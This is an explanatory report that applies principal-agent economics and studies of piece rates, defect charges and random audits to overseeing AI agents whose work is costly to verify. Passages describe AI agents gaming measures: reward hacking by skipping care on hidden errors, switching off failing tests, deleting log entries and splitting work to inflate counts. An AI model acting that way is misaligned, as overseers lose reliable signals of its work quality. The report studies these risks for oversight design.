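# Using cheap proxy signals to oversee AI agents whose outputs cannot be audited directly

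## Two cheap signals for work that is too costly to check

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, and cannot fully observe how the agent does it. Examples include an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a patient and a doctor. Economists call the conduct that the principal cannot observe hidden action, and the resulting problem moral hazard. Because results depend partly on luck, the outcome alone is weak evidence of how much care the agent took.

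The same structure appears when a person or firm delegates work to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses the economics and common law of agency to describe what can go wrong: the system may have information its user lacks, it has discretion over how to proceed, and its loyalty is uncertain. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

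The simplest remedy is to check the work. An audit is a check that reveals the true quality of a piece of work but takes substantial resources. A principal who could audit everything with almost no effort would have no problem, since she could reward care directly. When audits take too many resources, she can still easily track how much work gets done and how many errors come to light. Using these two counts sustains the quality of unaudited work in some settings and lowers it in others, and the principal can often find out in advance which setting she is in.

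### Why checking stays expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, set the cost of automating a task beside the cost of verifying the result. They write the cost to automate as

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP)),

where H stands for the complexity of the task, K_C for computing power, A for public knowledge and K_IP for proprietary knowledge. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t / S,

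where w is the wage of the expert who does the verifying, S is that expert's experience, and t is the feedback latency, the time that passes before the outcome shows whether the work was right. Doubling the computing power halves the first cost. Computing power does not appear in the second formula at all.

Feedback latency has the largest effect in the second formula. A compiler, the program that translates source code for a machine, reports an error within milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Catalini and colleagues count that whole wait as a cost, even if the active checking took only an afternoon, because the person who signed off on the decision stays liable for any error not yet found. An experienced verifier checks faster but also earns a higher wage, which offsets some of the savings and may exceed them.

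In this model, a task is safe to hand over when a machine does it for less than the human wage and a person can verify the work within the budget the task justifies. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify are the dangerous ones, because firms still have a private reason to automate them.

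The two cost curves are assumed rather than estimated from data. The prediction that the gap must widen therefore depends on human verification staying slow, and Catalini and colleagues list tools that could speed it up. It is harder to dispute their more modest observation that a principal who can judge one agent's output cannot do the same for a hundred agents running at once. They also don't think a second AI system solves the problem. A checker that shares the worker's training tends to miss the same mistakes, which gives the principal false confidence. Purely mechanical checks, such as a unit test (a small program that checks whether another program gives the right output), do become cheap, but people still have to check for whatever they miss.

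### Throughput and visible errors

Throughput is the amount of completed work the principal can count in a given period. A visible error is one she notices without a special check, for example because a program crashes, a customer complains, or the figures in a report don't add up. A hidden error is one that only an audit or the passage of time would reveal. Oversight based on throughput and visible errors has no established name, so this report calls it "two-signal design".

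Managers have long used a similar method. Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, advised managers in his book *High Output Management* to pair their indicators so that "both effect and counter-effect are measured". *Leadership Library*, a collection of book extracts, quotes his warehouse example at length. A manager who watches only inventory levels will drive them down until shortages appear, so she should also count shortages. For administrative work, where the natural indicators are quantities, Grove wanted the second indicator to stress quality.

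Pairing signals is a defence against Goodhart's law. Catalini and colleagues quote the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed the pattern in monetary policy in 1975.

The warehouse is an easy case because a shortage nearly always comes to light when somebody finds the shelf empty. An error in a contract, a data set or a piece of software may go unnoticed for years. If the quality indicator is a count of visible errors, the manager has measured the effect and only part of the counter-effect, and that part is not a representative sample. Holmström (2016) notes in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that consumer feedback has the same weakness: unhappy customers complain more readily than happy ones give praise, some who complain have merely had a bad day,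 and some important customers have no time to respond.

### When a second signal helps

The question of whether the principal should use such a flawed second signal has a known answer, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the agent chooses a level of effort e that the principal cannot see. The result is x = e + ε, where ε is luck, and the principal pays the agent an amount that depends on x. The agent dislikes risk, and pay that varies with x exposes the agent to luck. The principal must compensate for that exposure to hire anyone, so she wants pay to follow effort as closely as her evidence allows. The best contract pays a bonus when the result is more likely under high effort than under low effort, and imposes a penalty when it is less likely.

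Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a further signal y improves that contract. His answer has become known as the informativeness principle: y has value if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what x already carries. Formally, y is worthless exactly when the joint distribution of the two signals splits as

f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x),

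because then, once x is known, the distribution of y no longer depends on effort. Burglary insurance gives an illustration. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but have no effect on how much the burglar takes, the occurrence of a break-in contains all the evidence about precautions. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible for the event and cover the loss in full, whatever its size.

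The result holds for any informative signal, however noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect and write into the contract. A count of visible errors gives the principal information about care that throughput does not, so by this principle it belongs in the contract.

The principle has limits that matter for a two-signal design. It shows that a signal has some value, but not how much. It may fail if the principal has restricted herself to a simple class of contracts, such as linear ones. Holmström also had to assume that the agent's best choice under the contract is unique, which he found very difficult to validate in general. Even so, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, a later restatement, reports that researchers regard the principle as the most robust result in the field. The most consequential restriction is the assumption that the agent chooses only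 one thing, effort, so evidence about effort is evidence about everything the principal cares about.

### When a second signal misleads

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, dropped that restriction to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where good, objective measures of output exist. In their model, the agent divides attention among several tasks, and rewarding one task draws attention away from the others.

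In the compact version in Holmström's lecture, the agent has two tasks. The principal measures the first, quantity, perfectly (x₁ = e₁). She measures the second, something like quality or reputation, with noise (x₂ = e₂ + ε₂). She pays a fixed sum plus α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. Suppose the agent divides working time between the tasks and finds an hour on either equally tiring. If α₁ exceeds α₂, the agent spends every hour on quantity. The principal must set the two rates equal to get any attention for quality.

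But a strong reward for a noisily measured task exposes the agent to risk. In the one-task version of the model, the best reward rate is α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and c″ is how quickly the burden of extra effort rises. As σ² grows, the best rate falls towards zero. When two tasks compete for the same hours, the rate on quantity has to fall as well. If the principal cannot measure quality at all, her best option is to pay a flat wage and rely on whatever effort the agent would put in anyway.

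The principal can therefore encourage work that is hard to measure either by rewarding a poor measure of it or by weakening the reward for work that competes with it. It also follows that the principal should sometimes leave a signal out of the contract even if it is accurate and fully under the agent's control. This does not contradict the 1979 result, because throughput is still good evidence of effort on throughput, but the principal also wanted something else.

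### A formula for pay

A simple formula makes the two results concrete. Let the agent's pay be

aN − bV,

where N is the number of tasks done, V is the number of visible errors, a is the reward per task and b is the charge per visible error. The formula is linear, which protects it against one common trick. A salesperson with a monthly target, as Holmström points out, has reason to push sales into the next month once the target is met or out of reach. Under a linear scheme one more sale always earns the same amount, so shifting its date gains nothing.

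Now suppose that each error, visible or hidden, does harm L to the principal, that a share d of all errors surfaces, and that the agent cannot tell which errors those will be. An error then costs the agent b with probability d, or bd on average. It costs the principal L. The two agree when bd = L, which gives

b = L/d.

At that charge the agent takes full care, meaning care up to the point where a little more would cost as much as the harm it prevents. The hidden errors receive the same attention as the visible ones, because at the moment of working they are the same errors. If a also equals the value of a finished task to the principal, the agent strikes the right balance between speed and care too. (The principal can take back a fixed sum so that she does not give away the entire gain.)

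Suppose an error causes harm L = 10. If half of all errors are discovered (d = 0.5), the charge for each discovered error is b = 20. If one in a hundred is discovered (d = 0.01), the charge is b = 1,000. If the principal still charges 20 in the second case, the agent's average charge per error is 0.2, one fiftieth of the harm.

Both charges average 10 per error, so a risk-neutral agent, who cares only about averages, will respond to them identically. A risk-averse agent will respond differently because the standard deviation of the charge for a single error is 10 in the first case and about 99.5 in the second. The variance is therefore 99 times as large, and in the linear model the compensation an agent needs for bearing risk rises in proportion to variance. This makes risk neutrality a strong assumption when few errors are detected, though it is harmless when most are.

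The principal must also be able to collect the penalty. This requires V to be verifiable, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define as meaning that the parties can write an enforceable contract on it. At b = 1,000, a worker who earns 5 per task would lose the pay for 200 tasks over one visible error. Few workers would sign such a contract, and some could not pay. In theory, as Holmström remarks in a footnote, an arbitrarily small chance of being checked will keep the agent in line if the check is precise and penalties can be high enough. Random audits rely on the same logic. Holmström's lecture describes a related construction by the economist James Mirrlees, with ever more lenient standards and ever harsher punishments, and calls it extremely unrealistic.

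The principal also needs to know d, the share of errors that surface, and she can't get it from either signal. Five visible errors are consistent with five hidden errors or with five hundred. If she believes that 2% of errors surface when the truth is 1%, she sets b at 500 and the agent bears only half the harm on average. She can correct her estimate only by auditing some of the work or waiting a long time.

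### When the agent can tell which errors will surface

All of this assumes that the agent can't tell which errors will become visible. If it can, or if training can reveal which ones will, the errors are separable. For example, a programmer may know which parts of a program the tests cover, and a report writer may know that the client reads the summary but never opens the appendix.

When errors are separable, the agent earns nothing by taking care over hidden errors. That care leaves V unchanged, so b doesn't apply, and the agent loses a for each task it could have done in that time. Raising b makes this worse. The agent takes more care over visible errors, and where the two kinds of care compete for the same hours, some of that time comes from care over hidden errors. This is the multitask model with three activities, of which the principal measures two.

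An invented example shows how this looks to the principal. Suppose an agent at first guards equally against hidden and visible errors, then stops guarding against hidden ones and uses the saved time partly to do extra tasks and partly to avoid visible errors. A finished task is worth 5 to the principal, each error does harm of 10, a = 5 and b = 20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done | 100 | 120 |
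| Visible errors | 5 | 3 |
| Hidden errors | 5 | 18 |
| All errors | 10 | 21 |
| Share of errors that surface | 50% | 14% |
| Agent's pay | 400 | 540 |
| Value of the tasks less the harm | 400 | 390 |

Throughput has risen by a fifth and visible errors have fallen by two fifths, so both signals have improved. Total errors have more than doubled, from 10 to 21. Before the change, pay matched the value of the work exactly, as b = L/d is meant to ensure. Afterwards the principal pays 35% more for work worth slightly less. (The fall in value depends on the worth of a task. Above 5.5 per task the extra output would outweigh the extra harm, though the agent's pay would still overstate the gain.)

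Suppose an audit now reveals that only one error in seven surfaces. The formula then gives b = 70, and pay for the second period would be 390. This is correct as bookkeeping but creates a perverse incentive, because the agent now gains 70 for each visible error it avoids and still gains nothing for avoiding a hidden one. The agent shifts more care to the visible errors, the share that surfaces falls again, and the next correction requires an even higher charge. When errors are separable, the agent chooses d, so no fixed value of b can be right.

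### AI systems and the absence of wages

A contract with the company that sells an AI system can follow the formula directly, because the company can be paid and fined. The system itself receives no wage and pays no fines, so the two signals affect it in other ways.

In training, a developer lets a model attempt many tasks and gives each attempt a reward score that rises with work completed and falls with errors detected. The developer then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Some of the assumptions about wages are easier to meet here, because the score can go as low as the developer likes and the penalty is easy to collect. The score is still noisy, however. If checks detect 1% of errors (d = 0.01), the developer has to generate about 10,000 errors to detect 100, compared with 200 if d = 0.5. Separability also arises more easily, because the model does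 not need to understand the checks. If some attempts finish more work by skipping the care that prevents hidden errors, they score higher and training reinforces them. This is one route to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

The signals also affect which model a firm chooses. The two columns of the table could also describe two competing models that a firm has tried for a month each. The firm sees 100 tasks and 5 errors from one and 120 tasks and 3 errors from the other, so it picks the second. Neither model responded to an incentive, but the firm still selected for hidden errors because it compared the models on a measure that omits them. The more models it compares, the more likely it is that one of them has a good record because of hidden errors.

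An operator who sees a good record may also give a system more permissions, such as merging code into a product without human review or spending larger sums without approval. But review was one of the ways errors were found. With less of it, d falls and fewer errors are visible, so the record improves further even though the quality of the work stays the same or declines.

### Four questions for any case

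Whether a two-signal design supports careful work or undermines it depends largely on the answers to four questions.

1. Can the agent tell which errors will surface? If it cannot, a charge on visible errors protects the hidden part of the work too, and the principal's remaining task is to set the charge high enough. If it can, a higher charge moves care away from the hidden part. For an AI system the question covers whatever training or selection could pick up, whether or not the system could state it.

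2. Can the principal trace an error to its maker? Holmström works through the case of a repairman whose machine may also break down because of a part outside his control. If the principal can determine which part failed, she can pay him more when the failure was not his, and the same effort becomes cheaper to obtain. An error that surfaces but belongs to nobody in particular is, for the purposes of pay, a hidden one. If half of all errors surface and the principal can trace a fifth of those, the effective value of d is 0.1, and with L = 10 the charge must rise from 20 to 100.

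3. Does the error surface in time? A charge has no effect if it arrives after the worker has left, or after the developer has finished training the model and the operator has replaced it with another. Delay can be bearable where the principal is able to hold back part of the payment, as firms do when executives must wait before selling their shares. It is harder to see what an operator could hold back from a model.

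4. Can the agent alter the signal? At the American bank Wells Fargo, a case that Holmström discusses, branch managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts for customers who knew nothing about them. The accounts counted as sales and brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit, against $185 million in penalties and a much larger loss of reputation. Visible errors are open to the same treatment from the other side: an agent may be able to switch off a failing test, delete a log entry or talk a customer out of a complaint. If doing so is cheaper than taking care, a higher charge buys more of it.

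## Windscreen fitters paid by the job and charged for defects

Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, paid its fitters by the hour until January 1994. Over the next year and a half, it moved them to a piece rate, a fixed payment for each unit of work. A fitter whose windscreen broke because he had fitted it badly had to replace it at his own expense. The scheme was close to the formula aN − bV, with a reward for each job and a charge for each defect discovered. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (1996), the economist Edward Lazear used the firm's computer records to measure how the change affected output. A revised version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2000.

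### From hourly pay to pay per window

*Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a business-school teaching case by Hall, Lazear and Madigan (2000), describes a new computer system that recorded how many windows each Safelite fitter installed. Managers were astonished that the average was 2.5 a day, since fitting a windscreen took about an hour plus travel. According to one manager, some fitters spent too much of the day playing cards. Others lost time to bad directions, and in 10 to 20% of jobs the warehouse had supplied the wrong part.

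A fitter on an hourly wage had reason to meet the firm's minimum standard and little reason to exceed it. In Lazear's model, a fitter of ability A who installs N windows bears a burden of C(N)/A, so the same work weighs less on an abler person. Under an hourly wage everyone installs the minimum, which is too much for the least able fitter and too little for the ablest. Under a piece rate a, each fitter continues until the burden of one more window equals the payment for it:

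C′(N)/A = a.

A more able fitter reaches that point at a higher N. Lazear therefore expected average output to rise, the gap between fast and slow fitters to widen, and the job to attract people of greater ability.

Safelite paid about $20 per window and guaranteed about $11 an hour, roughly the old wage. In the simplest version, a fitter's weekly pay was max(W, aN), where W is the weekly guarantee, a is the rate per window and N is the number of windows he installed. Counting only windows, he had to install more than 22 in a 40-hour week, or 4.4 a day, to earn more than W. Payments for small jobs such as windscreen repairs lowered that threshold somewhat. Many fitters stayed below it, so an extra window added nothing to their pay that week. The main pressure on them to speed up was the risk of losing their job, since most firms eventually dismiss workers who repeatedly rely on such a guarantee.

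The guarantee limited how much pay fitters lost when bad weather, low winter demand or warehouse mistakes reduced the number of jobs they completed. According to Hall and colleagues, the original plan was to cut the guarantee by about 30% after twelve weeks. Fitters saw this as a pay cut that they could earn back by hurrying, and district managers feared that many would leave.

### The price of a broken windscreen

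Lazear writes that most defects at Safelite showed up rather quickly as broken windscreens, and that the firm could easily identify who had fitted them. The fitter had to install a new windscreen on his own time and pay the company for the glass before he got any more paying jobs.

This charge is close to what the formula b = L/d requires. The harm L to the firm is mainly the cost of a new windscreen and the labour to fit it, plus some annoyance to the customer. The fitter paid for the glass and lost about the time it would take him to earn another $20. If nearly every bad fit is discovered, d is close to 1 and the charge needs no multiplier. If only half had been discovered, Safelite would have had to charge for two windscreens each time, which fitters would have found much harder to accept.

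Safelite also used a second arrangement, which relied on peer pressure. When a customer reported a defect, the firm assigned the unpaid repair at random to someone in the shop that had done the job. In a shop of five, a careless fitter would have had only a one-in-five chance of doing his own repair, so the direct charge was much weaker. But everyone in the shop knew who had done the original work, and colleagues pressed careless fitters to improve or resign.

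### How much output rose

Lazear had 19 months of data on 3,707 fitters, most of whom had worked under both systems. After he dropped incomplete months, 31,104 monthly records remained. He measured output by the number of windows a fitter installed per eight-hour day.

| | Hourly pay | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Windows per fitter per day | 2.69 | 3.23 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Labour cost per window | $44.48 | $35.23 |

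Average output was 20% higher under the piece rate, but this difference also reflects changes in the weather, the season and the firm's management. To allow for these, Lazear regressed the logarithm of output on whether the fitter was on the piece rate, with separate terms for each month and year. The coefficient was 0.36. It fell to 0.20 when he added a term for each fitter to compare the same person's output under the two pay systems.

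Lazear reads these coefficients as gains of 36% and 20%. This common approximation for logarithms understates large effects, and the exact conversions are about 43% and 22%. ShareWillow's company newsletter *Safelite Auto Glass Increased Employee Output by 44% with Profit Sharing* quotes the higher figure of 44% from Lazear's work.

Based on the coefficients, five ninths of the gain came from the same fitters producing more. Most of the rest came from a change in who worked at Safelite, though the order in which the firm introduced the scheme may have contributed. The monthly departure rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points, or a fifth of the usual rate, but not among the most productive fitters. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, nearly all because the people most likely to take it left and the firm hired others who took less.

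The gain lasted after the novelty wore off. In another regression, the coefficient rose from 0.29 at the switch to 0.55 a year later, although some of that growth may again reflect slower fitters leaving. A given fitter's pay rose by 9.6%, about half as much as his output.

Lazear maintains that the 0.20 can only be the effect of incentives. This seems a little strong, since Safelite did not choose at random which fitters to switch first. If a district improved its dispatching just as it switched to the piece rate, the improvement would appear in the regression as an effect of the piece rate. The effect is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

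There is much less evidence on quality. Lazear gives no count of broken windscreens or complaints before and after the change. He describes the rule for defects and makes a sound argument, based on incentives, that it induces fitters to take the appropriate amount of care.

### Why two signals were enough

The argument is persuasive because all four questions have favourable answers at Safelite. A fitter who hurries a job raises the chance of a break that somebody will soon notice, and he has few ways to do bad work without running this risk. One possible exception is a weak adhesive bond, which could hold for years and fail only in a crash. The charge would give a fitter no reason to worry about it.

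Each job also had one fitter, whose name was in the computer system. Some breaks must have been due to flawed glass, but warehouse staff checked the parts for scratches and cracks before loading them, so fewer fitters would have paid for someone else's mistake. The number of defects was arguably a fairer measure of a fitter's work than the number of windows installed, which depended on dispatchers, customers and the weather.

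How quickly defects appeared mattered because about 3.5% of fitters stopped working for Safelite each month. If that rate held steady, nearly all the fitters responsible for defects that appeared within a month would still work there, but about a third of those responsible for defects that took a year to appear would have left.

Fitters could not easily alter either signal. A fitter could hardly invent a job, because a customer or insurer had to pay for it. He could perhaps have talked a customer out of complaining, but in the markets Safelite had reorganised, customers called a central telephone unit rather than the fitter.

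### Factories that counted only quantity

Lazear's study does not show what would have happened to quality without the charge for defects. A field experiment in Chinese factories, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), comes close to that case. The researchers added a bonus for quantity to workers' base pay. The factories' managers normally saw only how much each worker produced, but the researchers also hired inspectors to check quality without telling the workers.

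The bonus raised a in the pay formula while b stayed at zero, and the inspectors measured errors that workers were not charged for. The inspections had to be secret because workers who knew about them would have had a reason to protect quality, and the researchers would then have measured the combined effect of a bonus and an audit.

In the 2013 version of the study, Hong and colleagues report more than 2,200 observations on 126 workers. They found that the bonus greatly increased quantity and sharply reduced quality among workers whose base pay was a flat wage. Among workers whose base pay was already a piece rate, they found a small increase in quantity and no effect on quality. They are more cautious in the published version of 2018, where they report that workers traded quality for quantity but that the effect was statistically significant only in the flat-wage group.

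The flat-wage group is the closer parallel to Safelite, whose fitters also moved from pay for time to pay for output. The multitask model predicts the flat-wage group's loss of quality.

The result for the piece-rate group is easier to misread. These workers already had a reason to hurry before the experiment, so the bonus changed their incentives less, and they may have already sacrificed some care for speed. If quality stays the same after a new bonus, it may have been low all along. A principal who wants to know whether a quantity target has harmed unseen work needs to know the level of quality as well as the change in it.

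The two studies together make it likely that the charge for defects protected quality at Safelite. They don't prove it, because they covered different jobs, workers and countries, and neither compared the same piece rate with and without a charge. The factory results also aren't evidence against the two-signal design, because the managers there used only one signal.

### Piece rates as evidence of monitoring

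Paying workers for quantity does not always lower quality, even if the contract contains no charge for errors. The evidence on this is mixed, and Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) tried to explain why in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*. Using a theoretical model and a series of laboratory and field experiments, they showed that a piece rate can produce more and better output than a fixed wage.

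Their explanation depends on what workers believe about the employer. A worker usually doesn't know how good her employer is at spotting bad work. An employer who can't spot it risks paying for a lot of bad work if she pays per piece. So when an employer offers a piece rate, the worker infers that the employer is probably good at monitoring, and takes more care.

An invented example shows how this effect competes with the one in the multitask model. Suppose a worker would lose 50, perhaps through dismissal, if the employer noticed a careless piece. The time that care takes is worth 5 to a worker on a fixed wage and 8 to a worker on a piece rate, who could use it to make more pieces. The worker on the fixed wage puts the chance of detection at 5%, expects to lose 2.5 by being careless, and so doesn't bother with care.

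If the offer of a piece rate raises the worker's estimate to 30%, the expected cost of carelessness becomes 15, which exceeds the 8 that care costs, so the worker takes care. If it raises the estimate only to 10%, the expected cost is 5 and the worker stays careless. The piece rate improves quality only when it raises the estimate enough to outweigh the extra value of speed.

Organizations and Markets' *Piece Rates and Multitasking* (2015), a blog post about the study, notes that an employer who gives up measurement altogether may look sophisticated and experienced, or merely too lazy to pay attention. Which of these a worker infers will depend on what else the worker knows about the employer, so it doesn't follow that an employer should always measure something to look attentive.

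The effect depends on workers being unsure how closely their work is inspected. A worker who sees careless pieces go through week after week will lower that estimate again, whatever the contract seemed to imply at first. This may be part of why quality fell in the Chinese factories. Workers who had spent months under managers who looked only at quantity had little reason to take a new bonus as evidence of close inspection.

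In a two-signal design, workers respond to their belief about d, the share of errors that surface, and they may overestimate it. Overestimating d can keep them careful with hidden work for a while at no cost to the principal, but she can't rely on this indefinitely unless she sometimes catches hidden errors.

### What is missing when an AI agent does the work

Lazear thought piece rates suited Safelite especially well because output was easy to measure and the firm could detect quality problems and identify who was responsible. He doubted that they would suit managerial and professional jobs as well. Writing a report and making a large change to a program are professional jobs, and they are no easier to judge when an AI agent does them.

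Even the count of completed work is less reliable for AI agents than for windscreen fitters. The glass trade has a standard measure of difficulty, which rates a windscreen at 3.4 hours and any other car window at 1.5, so a firm can adjust its piece rates for harder jobs. Nobody has an equivalent measure for reports or code changes. An agent can also inflate its output by splitting one change into five if it is credited per change, or by padding if it is credited for length.

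An AI agent's defects also behave differently from a fitter's. A wrong figure in a report's appendix breaks nothing. In a large code change, a misspelt function name makes the program fail at once, but a fault may also lie in a routine that runs only at the end of the financial year. Careful spelling does nothing to prevent that second fault, so an agent can avoid the errors that show up immediately without avoiding the ones that don't, which a fitter mostly could not do.

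When something goes wrong, the operator may not be able to tell whose error it was. A program can fail after a large change because the agent wrote bad code, because the change exposed a fault in older code, or because the person who made the request left out a requirement. Firms can count the changes they later undo, but the count doesn't show why each change failed. The same problem arises with a report when the agent has accurately copied a mistake from its source.

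An AI agent pays no fines, so any charge has to fall on the company that sells it. The nearest equivalent of Safelite's rule is a contract that requires the company to redo faulty work for free, though the company will hear only about the faults that clients find.

An operator can also stop using an agent whose work often needs redoing, much as colleagues at Safelite pressed careless fitters to resign. This works for windscreens because careless fitting soon leads to broken glass, but with reports it favours agents whose mistakes are hard to find.

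An operator also cannot assume that the effect in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* carries over to AI agents. The workers in those experiments drew a conclusion from the employer's choice of contract, and an AI agent has no contract. An operator could write in the instructions that an expert will check the work, but would have to audit some of the work to find out whether this makes that particular agent more careful about hidden errors.

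## Random checks on fundraisers and pollution auditors

A telephone fundraiser whose pay rises with each pledge can earn more by recording pledges that nobody made. The people she names don't know about it, so they never complain. Fining her for the false pledges the firm discovers will not stop her, because it discovers almost none. The firm can discover more by calling back a random sample of the supposed donors.

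Suppose a share d of errors surfaces unaided and the principal audits a share p of all work at random. The share of errors that comes to light is then

d + p(1 − d).

In the earlier example, with harm L = 10 and d = 0.01, the right charge was 1,000 per discovered error. A 5% audit raises the share of errors discovered to about 6%, which lowers the right charge to about 168.

The audit helps most when errors are separable. Even an agent that knows which errors will surface without an audit can't tell which pieces of work the principal will check, so hidden errors also carry a risk. If either kind of error does harm of 10, the principal should set a penalty of 10 for an error that was certain to surface and 200 for one that only the 5% audit could expose. A single penalty for both would make the agent too careful about visible errors or too careless about hidden ones.

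### Fundraisers who could invent pledges

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied a call centre business whose fundraisers' pay depended on pledges they could invent. The firm called back a sample of the supposed donors to check whether the pledges were real.

A firm that makes fewer checks finds fewer false pledges, whether or not its staff cheat more. In the experiment, the firm therefore kept calling donors back but varied how many of the false pledges it reported to its staff. Where it reported few, checks seemed rare to the staff, but the researchers could still measure the cheating.

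Nagin and colleagues tested the "rational cheater" model, in which employees shirk whenever they stand to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction of the staff behaved as the model predicts and cheated more when checks seemed rarer, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the apparent audit rate at all. The difference was related to how well employees thought the firm treated them in general.

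A worker who doesn't respond to the audit rate may be honest or may cheat regardless. Suppose that faking a pledge saves 3 minutes, that the penalty is equivalent to losing 50 minutes, and that the apparent audit rate falls from 5% to 2%. The expected penalty then falls from 2.5 minutes to 1. Suppose also that lying bothers each worker as much as losing m minutes would. A worker cheats if the 3 minutes saved exceed the expected penalty plus m, so workers cheat at the 5% rate if m is below 0.5 and at the 2% rate if m is below 2. Only workers with m between 0.5 and 2 change their behaviour. Those above 2 are honest at both rates, and those below 0.5 cheat at both.

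### When cheating stops paying

For a worker with no scruples (m = 0), the condition is simple. If p is the audit rate, F the penalty for a false item that an audit exposes, and g the gain from faking it, cheating does not pay when

pF > g.

At an audit rate of 5%, deterring a worker who saves 3 minutes by faking an item takes a penalty worth more than 3/0.05 = 60 minutes. At 10%, the penalty must exceed 30 minutes. Deterrence depends on the audit rate the worker believes in, which is why Nagin and colleagues could change behaviour by changing only what the staff saw.

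The same reasoning appears in the economics of law enforcement. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated the chance of catching an offender and the size of the punishment as separate public choices, with spending on police and courts helping to determine the first. Since a larger fine costs little more to impose than a smaller one, this again suggests making checks rare and penalties very large.

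Such penalties are hard to collect, and honest work can also fail the check. A real donor may have forgotten the call or changed her mind. If honest items fail an audit with probability q, and false ones always fail, the condition becomes p(1 − q)F > g. With q = 10%, the penalty in the example must exceed about 67 minutes instead of 60. An honest worker then loses only a third of a minute per item on average, but the loss comes as rare, severe penalties for people who did nothing wrong.

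A check with a mild penalty may fail to improve quality and still worsen other behavior. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored only the quality of that work. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. It made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty, and it had no effect on theft (about 10% of participants stole). The formula pF > g would predict the result on quality, since raising p achieves little if F is small, but it does not account for the loss of punctuality.

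A 5% audit will usually miss a single false item, but it has a fair chance of exposing a habit. If a fundraiser invents twenty pledges and the firm checks each pledge with an independent probability of 5%, it catches at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

To reach 95%, the firm would need either 59 false pledges to find or an audit rate of about 14%.

The chance of catching invented pledges depends on how the firm draws its sample. If it picks one working day in twenty and checks every pledge from that day, a fundraiser who invents all twenty pledges on the same day has a 95% chance of going undetected. This is true even though the firm checks as many pledges as it would by sampling them individually.

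The penalty may also be one that the firm can impose only once, such as dismissal. Someone who fakes twenty items at 3 minutes each saves an hour. If the firm reviews the results at the end and has a 64% chance of catching her, the threat of dismissal deters her only if the job is worth more to her than about 94 minutes of work. If she fakes a hundred items, she saves five hours but is almost certain to be caught, so the job must be worth slightly more than five hours. Most jobs are worth far more than that, though perhaps not to someone who plans to leave next week.

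### Pollution auditors hired by the plants they audited

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside audit firm, which visits three times a year and measures what the plant releases into the air and water. The plant chose and paid the firm. The state regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for false reporting, but it thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

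*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, to change this. Audit prices alone suggested that auditors often skipped the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000.

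The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the auditors' readings and measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later. These were the back-checks.
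4. From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or letting the results affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

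| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, as auditors reported them | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over measured compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between report and back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

"Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for dust, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who never took a sample apparently wrote down a legal but unremarkable number, even for plants where a real reading would have been lower.

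The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system, so the improvement was not just due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

### From truthful reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed system. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

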